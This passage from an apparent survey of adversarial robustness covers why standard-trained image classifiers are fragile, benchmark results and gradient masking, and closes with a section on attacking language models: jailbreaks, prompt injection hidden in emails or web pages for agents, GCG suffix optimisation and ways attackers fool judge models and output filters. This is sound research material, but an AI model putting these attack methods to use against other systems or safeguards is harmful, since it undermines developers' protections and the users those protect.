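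If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. An image perturbed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so its label doesn't change. The distribution in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because normal distributions have no outer limit and the two classes overlap.

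The weakest step in the argument is the move from the images in a dataset to all possible images. Tramèr and colleagues found that people read some MNIST test images as a different digit after changes of at most 0.3, although the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. So the measurements make it likely that some classifier is accurate and robust on these test sets, but they are weaker evidence about images in general. Tsipras and colleagues had also pointed out that models may still use fragile features for accuracy even where such a classifier exists.

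Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to current training methods. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the original network could be improved on both measures. Standard training with dropout still had the highest clean accuracy, at 96.7%, but its accuracy under attack was only 1.5%.

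### What gradient descent prefers

If robust and fragile networks fit the training data equally well, the training algorithm determines which kind results. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias. This bias is one explanation of why large networks do well on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise the training set.

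For some networks, mathematicians know what gradient descent prefers. Take a two-layer ReLU network with two classes, trained on the logistic loss in extremely small steps. Once it fits every training example, its parameters keep growing, and the ratios between them approach a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yₙ · f(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example

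Here f(x) is the network's output. The preference is for small parameters that still give every example a margin of at least 1. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the training points, which helps ℓ2 robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that the same preference can have the opposite effect in a two-layer network.

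Their illustration works for any even number of features. With 10,000 features, there are 10,000 training inputs, each with the value 100 in its own feature and 0 everywhere else. Half have the label +1 and half −1. The network has one ReLU unit per training input, and its output is the sum of the units for +1 inputs minus the sum of the units for −1 inputs. Compare two ways of setting the units:

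- **With a threshold:** unit j computes 0.02·xⱼ − 1. This is 1 on its own input and −1 on every other, where the ReLU turns it into 0.
- **Without a threshold:** unit j computes 0.01·xⱼ, which is 1 on its own input and exactly 0 on every other.

Both networks output +1 or −1 correctly on every training input, so their training losses are identical. The network with thresholds changes an answer only under a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at least 50. An adversary can fool the other network on an input labelled +1 by raising each of the 5,000 features that belong to −1 inputs by 0.04. Each corresponding unit then outputs 0.0004, and together these outputs add up to 2, which lowers the network's output from +1 to −1. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 2.83 and would activate no extra units in the network with thresholds. Yet the fragile network has the smaller parameters, so it is the better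 solution by the criterion above.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the first-order conditions is fragile if both labels are reasonably common and the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and all have length √d, where d is the number of features. Adding or subtracting one fixed vector flips such a network's answer on every training example. With m examples, the vector's length is proportional to √(d/m), whereas a network exists that can withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. The result holds whatever the network's width and starting parameters.

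The number of examples has to be small: it can be proportional to d if the inputs are almost exactly perpendicular, but only to about √d if they point in random directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 pixel values. In experiments on random inputs with random labels, the same kind of vector worked for datasets of up to d^1.5 examples. It flipped the predictions for all the examples with the smallest margins, which made up at least 92% of each dataset. But Vardi and colleagues trained these networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which takes far longer than is usual in practice.

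Their theorem also covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new data drawn from k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all examples from one cluster have the same label. With a training set only slightly larger than k, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of d, the trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but one vector with a length proportional to √(d/k) flips its answer on almost all of them. A robust network exists here too, and withstands perturbations as large as √d/8.

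The fragile network is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, so small changes in each direction add up. The robust network responds to only one of these directions near any given example. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is as accurate as the trained network and far more robust. The data therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier in this setting, but gradient descent doesn't find one. The proofs depend on having two layers and well-separated clusters, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism explains the fragility of deep networks trained on photographs.

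### How much data robustness takes

In other settings, the training data are enough for an accurate classifier but not for a robust one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes of normally distributed inputs with means θ* and −θ*, where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about d^¼. A single labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error, using the example itself as the weights. For a robust classifier, the number of examples must grow roughly as ε²√d. With fewer than that, up to a logarithmic factor, no learning algorithm does much better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

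The linear formula explains the gap. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If the weights come from one example, each weight is mostly noise. On a new input, the noise largely cancels and the signal adds up, so the average margin is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, and the classifier is almost always right. But the adversary reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, in which noise doesn't cancel. That sum is about 41,000, so an adversary with ε = 0.5 reduces the margin by about 20,000 and fools the classifier nearly every time. Averaging 25 examples cuts the standard deviation of the noise in each weight to 1 and the sum to about 11,700. The same adversary then reduces the margin by only about 5,800, and the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

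The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but not if each feature is first rounded to the nearer of the two values. They suggest that this is why MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white pixels, is an easy case. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network did almost as well on attacked test images as on attacked training images on MNIST, but about 50 percentage points worse on CIFAR-10.

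In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a more extreme case. All features but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and the label depends on them through some arbitrary rule. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number. Its sign gives 100% clean accuracy, but an adversary can set it to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which means seeing almost every combination of the other features. With 17 features, the other 16 have 65,536 combinations, and any learning algorithm trained on 1,000 examples has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule, unlike in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

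Prach and Lampert found a similar structure in CIFAR-10, even though arbitrary rules are a worst case and the patterns in photographs are much easier to learn. Some directions in the space of images contain only a tiny part of the variation between images, too little for a robust classifier to use, yet networks given only those directions reached high clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert also found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

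### Changing the data and keeping the training

If fragility comes from the patterns in the data that training rewards, changing the data should change how robust a model is after standard training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary adds to each input the allowed change δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Standard training favours features that reduce the loss, whether or not they are robust.

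To build a dataset with mainly robust features, Ilyas and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They treated the values in its last layer before the class scores as its features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, changed it by gradient descent until its features were close to those of x, and gave it x's label. Whatever remains of the random starting image has no systematic connection to that label, so the main useful features in the new dataset should be the ones the network uses.

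They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a network trained in the standard way. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Training method | Clean images | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
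| Original images | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt from robust network's features | Standard | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Same, starting from random noise | Standard | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Rebuilt from standard network's features | Standard | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the rebuilt images gave 48.2% accuracy under attack at the smaller perturbation budget, compared with 4.5% for the original images. The control network was slightly more accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness, so the rebuilding process alone does not explain the gain. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain it, because attacks with up to 2,500 steps and a different loss lowered accuracy by no more than 2%. The result held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features.

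A network's training method therefore doesn't determine how well it will do under attack. Standard training can produce some robustness if the data favour robust features, but the only way to know how much is to measure it. The experiment doesn't remove the need for adversarial training, though, because building the dataset required training a robust network first, and the network then trained on that dataset was much less robust than the first.

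Ilyas and colleagues also analysed maximum likelihood for two normally distributed classes. With unlimited data, it recovers the true means and variances, so the data alone determine how vulnerable the classifier is. Suppose one feature has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second, independent feature has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 0.02. The maximum-likelihood classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. It is almost never wrong on clean inputs, but an ℓ2 change of 0.12 is enough to flip its prediction on a typical input. Using only the first feature would give 97.7% clean accuracy and put a typical input at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary.

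### Learning from wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for good accuracy. They chose a new class for each training image, perturbed the image so that a standard network would assign it to that class, and labelled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, they limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat".

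Networks trained on these images were still fairly accurate on the original, correctly labelled test images. When the new labels were random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. In another version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible content would misclassify the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help classify ordinary images.

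This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network often works in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found that those that learned best from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

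### Objections to the "features" account

Gabriel Goh argued that the perturbations might add a little robust information about the new label, which would account for some of the accuracy in the random version. Ilyas and colleagues accept that a small amount leaks. This leakage can't explain the accuracy in the version with consistent wrong labels, where relying on robust features would give the wrong answer.

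Goh also objected to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Adding a useless, easily perturbed quantity to a robust feature can produce a feature that meets the definition, although all its useful information is robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but reply that networks trained on the mislabelled datasets could not have learned to classify real images from features of that kind.

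Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them does not learn to classify real images, so they look like quirks of one network rather than features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can have other causes, so their title overstates the case. Their experiments show that non-robust features are one cause, but not what share of adversarial examples these features account for.

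Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, accept that non-robust features exist but question whether they are separate from what people see. A network might respond to a small part of a recognisable pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can change without affecting the rest. They trained networks on mislabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images rebuilt from the features of robust networks. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, accuracy should have been no better than chance.

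With random wrong labels, accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. With consistent wrong labels, which rule out leakage, accuracy was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the ImageNet version. The evidence for overlap is therefore fairly strong on ImageNet and weak on CIFAR-10. Where the two kinds of feature overlap, removing artefacts from a dataset would not be enough for standard training to produce robust networks, because the fragile patterns are parts of the objects themselves.

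## Tests of image models trained for accuracy

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench includes one network with standard training for reference, a WideResNet-28-10. It classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.0%, and it ranks last of 99 entries. The leading entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% accuracy under the same attack. MeanSparse has 75.28%, but it ranks second because another attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

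### When every model scores zero

A score of 0.0% means that AutoAttack found an adversarial example within the budget for practically every image, but it doesn't show how much of the budget the attack needed. A network that fails at 0.5/255 and one that withstands everything up to 6/255 both score zero at 8/255. Statisticians call this a floor effect, where a test is too hard to separate the weakest candidates. The entry just above the standard network also scores 0.00%, although its developers designed it for robustness, and the three above that score between 0.26% and 1.35%.

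The simplest way to compare the robustness of standard networks is to use a smaller perturbation budget. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Hou and Liu attacked kept 57.9% accuracy at 1/255 and 8.9% at 2/255, so budgets in that range can reveal differences between such networks. They are less useful for comparing adversarially trained networks, which all did well at these budgets.

Another remedy is to measure the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each image, as minimum-norm attacks do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the mean or median of these sizes for attacks with no size limit, since such attacks should always succeed. It also recommends plotting accuracy against the size limit, as Scionis and colleagues later did, and extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero.

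The mean and the median both summarise that curve. If misclassified images count as distance zero, the median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve. The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose the smallest perturbations for four images, in units of 1/255, are 1, 1, 1 and 9 for network A, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 for network B. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2, but B has the higher median, 2 against 1. Only the full curve shows that A's accuracy is 25% at both 1.5/255 and 8/255, while B's falls from 100% to 0%.

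Researchers were slow to adopt such curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers from three leading conferences gave results for only one perturbation threshold. The choice of threshold determined which model ranked higher in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), where 0.3 favoured the network of Mądry and colleagues, while 0.35 would have favoured Binary ABS, one of the paper's own models.

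### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, encountered the floor effect when they compared 18 ImageNet networks. The networks ranged from AlexNet, published in 2012, with 56.9% accuracy, to NASNet, with 82.7%. The attacker had full access to each network and had to make it give a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than making it give any wrong label. The best attacks still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost every network.

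Su and colleagues made the attack harder by requiring the wrong label's score to exceed all the others by a fixed margin. Success rates then varied, but they didn't track robustness. With a margin of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for mobile devices that was among the most vulnerable of the 18 by other measures. Networks produce scores on different scales, so the same margin may be much harder to reach on one network than on another.

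They therefore compared the smallest successful perturbations and fitted a line to six of the networks:

ℓ∞ distance = [2.9 · ln(clean error) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

The formula gives a distance of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Halving the clean error reduces the distance by about 0.02. Su and colleagues concluded that researchers had sacrificed robustness in pursuing accuracy. The pattern held when they used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so differences in the images tested don't explain it.

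However, the six networks all lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the study beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Along such a frontier, accuracy can rise only where robustness falls, so the line had to slope downwards. The other twelve networks followed this pattern less closely. MobileNet-0.50-160 had an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but AlexNet was the most robust network in the study. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and generally more accurate. Architecture seems to have affected robustness more than accuracy or size did.

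The same study tested how well adversarial examples transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of networks. Examples built on the VGG networks, an early and simple convolutional design, fooled most of the others, while examples built on other networks mostly fooled only networks of the same family. A transferred attack is weaker than a direct one, so standard networks can keep some accuracy even at a large budget. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet and varied the training of both the attacked network and the substitute network used to build the attack. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacked networks.

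| Substitute network | Attacked network: standard training | Attacked network: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Which kind of network looks more robust depends on the substitute. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks at a budget of only 2/255, so an attack at 16/255 far exceeded what those networks had learned to resist. Croce and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transfer poorly from robust networks to standard ones, which disagrees with the bottom left figure. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, and differences in datasets and budgets may explain the disagreement. Neither 32.9% nor 26.6% is good evidence of how standard networks would fare against an attacker with full access.

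### Standard and robust networks under ℓ1 attacks

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked six standard classifiers and four adversarially trained ones. Their ℓ1 budget of 4 for CIFAR images would let an attacker change four colour values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The budget for the larger ImageNet images was 20. The table shows the success rates of three attacks on the standard networks, in per cent.

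| Dataset | Network | APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 76.0 |

These success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, differences in clean accuracy would make robustness harder to compare. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) ran PGD on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that take both images and text. LLaVA was more accurate at every attack strength, largely because it was more accurate before the attack.

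At the same budgets, the attacks succeeded on only about 8% to 29% of images for the adversarially trained networks. Two of these networks had a different architecture from the standard ones, but the other two closely resembled ResNet-18. APGD succeeded on 8.7% of images for the one trained on ℓ1 perturbations and 12.1% for the one trained on three norms with Maini and colleagues' method, compared with 96.0% for the standard ResNet-18. Small differences in design are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

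Shirian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to a few pixels, as people usually assume. They kept the total budget and added a cap c on each individual change:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

For every standard network and every attack, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. With caps chosen this way, the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by about 80%, and the attack spread its changes over nearly three times as many values. The cap had to apply during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran FMN without a cap on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255, the success rate fell to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when the same cap applied during the search. Standard networks are therefore vulnerable both to a few large changes and to many small ones.

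The capped tests also showed that APGD missed successful perturbations when it ran without a cap. Without one, it succeeded on 63.5% of images against ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With a cap of 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75% of the same images. A cap only removes options, so the true worst-case success rate without one must be at least as high. About 15 points of ViT-B/16's apparent robustness, by far the highest in the table, therefore came from the incomplete search.

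### 36 models and fixed transformations

Standard networks and their training sets have grown a great deal since AlexNet. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models learned from labelled images, some from images alone, and some from matching images with captions.

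The tests changed ImageNet pictures in six ways. Two laid translucent geometric patterns over the picture. A third shifted its hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount, and a fourth moved the object onto a black or noisy background. The last two came from existing collections. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery, sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the attack success rate within each category and then across the six.

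DINOv2-G, a network with 1.1 billion parameters, had the lowest average attack success rate, 10.3%. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images without labels. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had rates almost as low. ResNet-50 had one of the highest rates, at almost 50%. The training method made little difference on average: the rate was 27.9% for models trained on captions, 28.4% for those trained on images alone and 34.3% for those trained on labels, with wide overlap between the groups.

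Across the 36 models, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. These figures come from two separate fits, each of which ignores the other variable. Larger models usually have larger training sets (the correlation here was 0.59), so each fit credits one variable with part of the other's effect. Fitted together, they give

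success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times the data is then worth only half a point, while the effect of model size hardly changes.

The half-point estimate may be too low. Two of the models share an architecture and a method of selecting data, but one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. Their success rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a fall of about 3.5 points for every tenfold increase in data. That figure rests on a single pair, however. Two more versions of the same architecture, each trained on 2 billion images, had success rates of 18.5% and 24.0%. This gap is wider than that between the first two models, despite their sixfold difference in data, so the way developers choose images may matter more than the number they use.

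None of these trends describes robustness in the min-max sense. Most of the transformations were fixed in advance and the rest were drawn at random, so none was chosen to do the most harm to a given model on a given image. Zimmerli and colleagues report the most damaging pattern for each model, but they apply that pattern to every image instead of finding the worst pattern for each image. Searching for the worst change can give a very different result. In the tests of Kaufmann and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 cut the accuracy of a smaller DINOv2 model from 86.1% to 15.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work, so it is an open question whether their scaling trends would hold under such attacks.

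### Training on the masks

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether further training could make ResNet-50 robust to the geometric patterns. They trained it for three more epochs with patterns on half of the images. For one version, they used only a grid of triangles in one colour scheme, at an opacity of 64 out of 255.

That retraining was enough to protect the network against other shapes. Attacks using masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons succeeded less than 16% of the time, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original network. The researchers then put a hexagon pattern at double the training opacity over pictures from ten easily distinguished classes. The original network classified 26.2% of the pictures correctly, and the retrained one 87.2%. DINOv2-B, which had no training on masks, scored 86.5%. Six people, who saw 25 pictures at each level of opacity, averaged 93.3%.

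The version trained on one colour scheme did noticeably worse on two new ones. Training on two schemes reduced the drop on a third but didn't eliminate it. The version trained on the widest mixture of patterns did best when shape, layout and colour were all new. The retrained networks scored between 75% and 77% on clean ImageNet pictures, down from 80.0%.

Zimmerli and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks did not depend on the network's parameters, so there was no inner maximisation. The method is closer to ordinary data augmentation, where developers add altered copies of images to the training set. As with training on norm balls, the protection carried over only partly to other kinds of change.

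### Corruptions and natural shifts

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R belong to a separate tradition of testing, which measures how well a model performs in bad conditions or on unfamiliar images when nobody is attacking it. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, the corruption test, in 2019. It has 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 95 versions of each image. As Croce and colleagues explain, the score is an average over corruption types and severities. If a model recognises an image in 90 of the 95 versions, the image counts as about 95% correct in an average, but it would count as wrong in a worst-case test over the same versions.

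RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for the two kinds of test, and a few CIFAR-10 networks appear on both. The adversarially trained networks in the table all used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in training.

| Network | Clean images | Common corruptions | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 85.3% | 76.4% | 57.2% |
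| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with extra data | 91.1% | 81.8% | 65.9% |
| The same design, with extra data and improved augmentation | 92.2% | 82.8% | 66.6% |

A good corruption score is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. The standard network classifies almost three quarters of the corrupted images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images much less than on attacked ones. A network trained with AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each image, scores 89.1% on corruptions, higher than any of the ℓ∞-trained networks on that leaderboard.

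Natural shifts change where the images come from. Croce and colleagues tested robust CIFAR-10 models on a newly collected test set and on images of the same classes from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on both, but they also tended to have higher clean accuracy, which could partly explain this. Croce and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with those of Taori and colleagues, who had studied many ImageNet models under different shifts.

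A score on a natural shift also depends on what the training set contained. In the study of 36 models, larger training sets helped far more with the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R than with the corruptions of ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that huge collections of web images include paintings and sketches but few pictures with artificial noise or blur. Sketches are not much of a shift for a model trained on thousands of them. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) points out that researchers have studied large general-purpose vision models less under everyday perturbations than under deliberate attacks.

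### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A claim from June 2026 concerns networks trained for accuracy in an unusually literal way. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct answers. For each image, the network draws a label at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. To encourage exploration, half of the draws ignore the network's probabilities and pick any class with equal chance. The loss for one draw is

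−log(probability of the drawn label) × reward

This method resembles standard training. The network is updated only when the draw is right, and the update then uses the usual cross-entropy gradient. With ten classes, if the network gives the correct label a probability p, the draw is right with probability 0.05 + 0.5p. On average, each update is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by this probability, which lies between 0.05 and 0.55. Compared with standard training, the method gives less weight to images that the network gets wrong, and it adds noise.

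On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD, while the same network with standard training kept 5.0%. Their accuracies on clean images were 88.5% and 90.7%, respectively. The attack's ℓ2 budget was 7.0, fourteen times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 87% accuracy at 0.5, so it would be remarkable if a network without adversarial training truly kept 56% at 7.0.

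Zou and colleagues tried attacks that don't use the network's own gradients, and the reinforcement-learning network's advantage disappeared. Adversarial images made on the standard network lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, while images made directly on the reinforcement-learning network left it at 48.8%. The black-box attack was more effective than the white-box one, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

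AutoAttack gave similar results. Accuracy under its first component, APGD with cross-entropy, was 16.7% with reinforcement learning and 15.4% with standard training. For Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the figures were 12.0% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues treat the Square Attack figures as results for that attack alone. They may instead be the accuracy left after all four attacks, since AutoAttack runs its components in sequence and the reported figures never rise from one to the next. On either reading, reinforcement learning gave no meaningful protection.

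Measurements of the gradients explain why PGD failed. On the standard network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network it fell to about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. The gradients were also much smaller during the attack. As Zou and colleagues note, the adversarial examples still existed, but PGD had trouble finding them.

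They also combined reinforcement learning with TRADES, using one-step attacks in training, and this gain held up better. The combined network kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for TRADES with ordinary supervised training. On adversarial images transferred from the standard network, accuracy was 30.9% and 9.5% respectively. However, the reinforcement-learning schedule ran for 2,000 epochs and the supervised one for 100, so some of the difference may come from longer training.

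## Language models trained for likelihood

Large language models usually go through two kinds of training. Pretraining comes first. It chooses θ to

minimise over θ: −E[ Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ]

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of a document, and E is the average over the collected text. This is maximum likelihood again, with the next token as the label.

A pretrained model imitates its training text, including the abusive parts, and often doesn't follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on people's preferences between answers. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), one method for this, uses prompts x that each come with a preferred answer y and a rejected answer ŷ. It computes

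h = log[ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] − log[ p(ŷ | x) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

where p₀ is the probability before this stage of training, and it minimises the average of (h − 1/(2β))² for some constant β. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, h rises from 0 to 1.39. Other methods train a separate model to predict people's preferences and use its scores as rewards.

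Both objectives average the loss over collected examples, with no maximum over inputs. If an odd style of prompt makes up one in a million training prompts and produces a loss of 10, it adds only 0.00001 to the average loss. But an attacker who can put any request into that style can cause a loss of 10 every time. Developers often add known attacks to the training prompts, which includes them in the average, but the objective still includes no search for new ones.

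### Perturbation sets made of text

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. In a jailbreak, a malicious user tries to make the model produce something its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a malicious third party hides instructions in material that an honest user's model will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and banking software to carry out tasks.

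Neither attacker has an obvious norm ball. *MixAT* (2025) describes three kinds of change: rephrasing the prompt, altering or adding tokens, and slightly shifting the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. No formula can tell whether one text is a rephrasing of another. Added tokens form an exactly defined set, but it is enormous, with about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 32,000. Embedding shifts form a norm ball like those for images, but an attacker who can only type can't produce most of them.

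In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that bounding the attacker is harder in principle for text than for images. Image attacks need a limit because a model that answers "dog" has not failed if the attacker replaced the cat with a dog. But a language model should never give dangerous instructions, so researchers usually let the attacker write any prompt. Some attacks then succeed trivially, as when the model repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied, and no general rule separates these cases from real attacks.

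A claim about text robustness therefore has to describe the attacker in words. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, released a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 9 November 2026 to provide a common vocabulary for these descriptions. The draft, which concentrates on agents, classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

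Successful attacks are also harder to recognise in text. An image attack succeeds if the label changes, but judging whether a paragraph is harmful is less straightforward, and evaluators usually use another language model, called a judge, to do it. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. With a reliable judge, robustness measured under attack is still an upper bound on true robustness, but a judge that labels harmless answers as harmful can push the measured figure below the true one.

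Gradients are a poor guide to changes in text because a token can only be swapped for another token, which may be far away in the embedding space, whereas a pixel can change by 1/255. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps, tries them on the model and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise one 20-token suffix.

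### Aligned models under attack

Carlini and colleagues tested whether training a model to be harmless also makes it robust. They attacked GPT-2, an early model with no training for conversation; a version of LLaMA that could chat but had no safety training; and Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to avoid toxic answers. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation and had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The table gives the percentage success rates of two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, with the attacker's tokens placed before or after the user's question.

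| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
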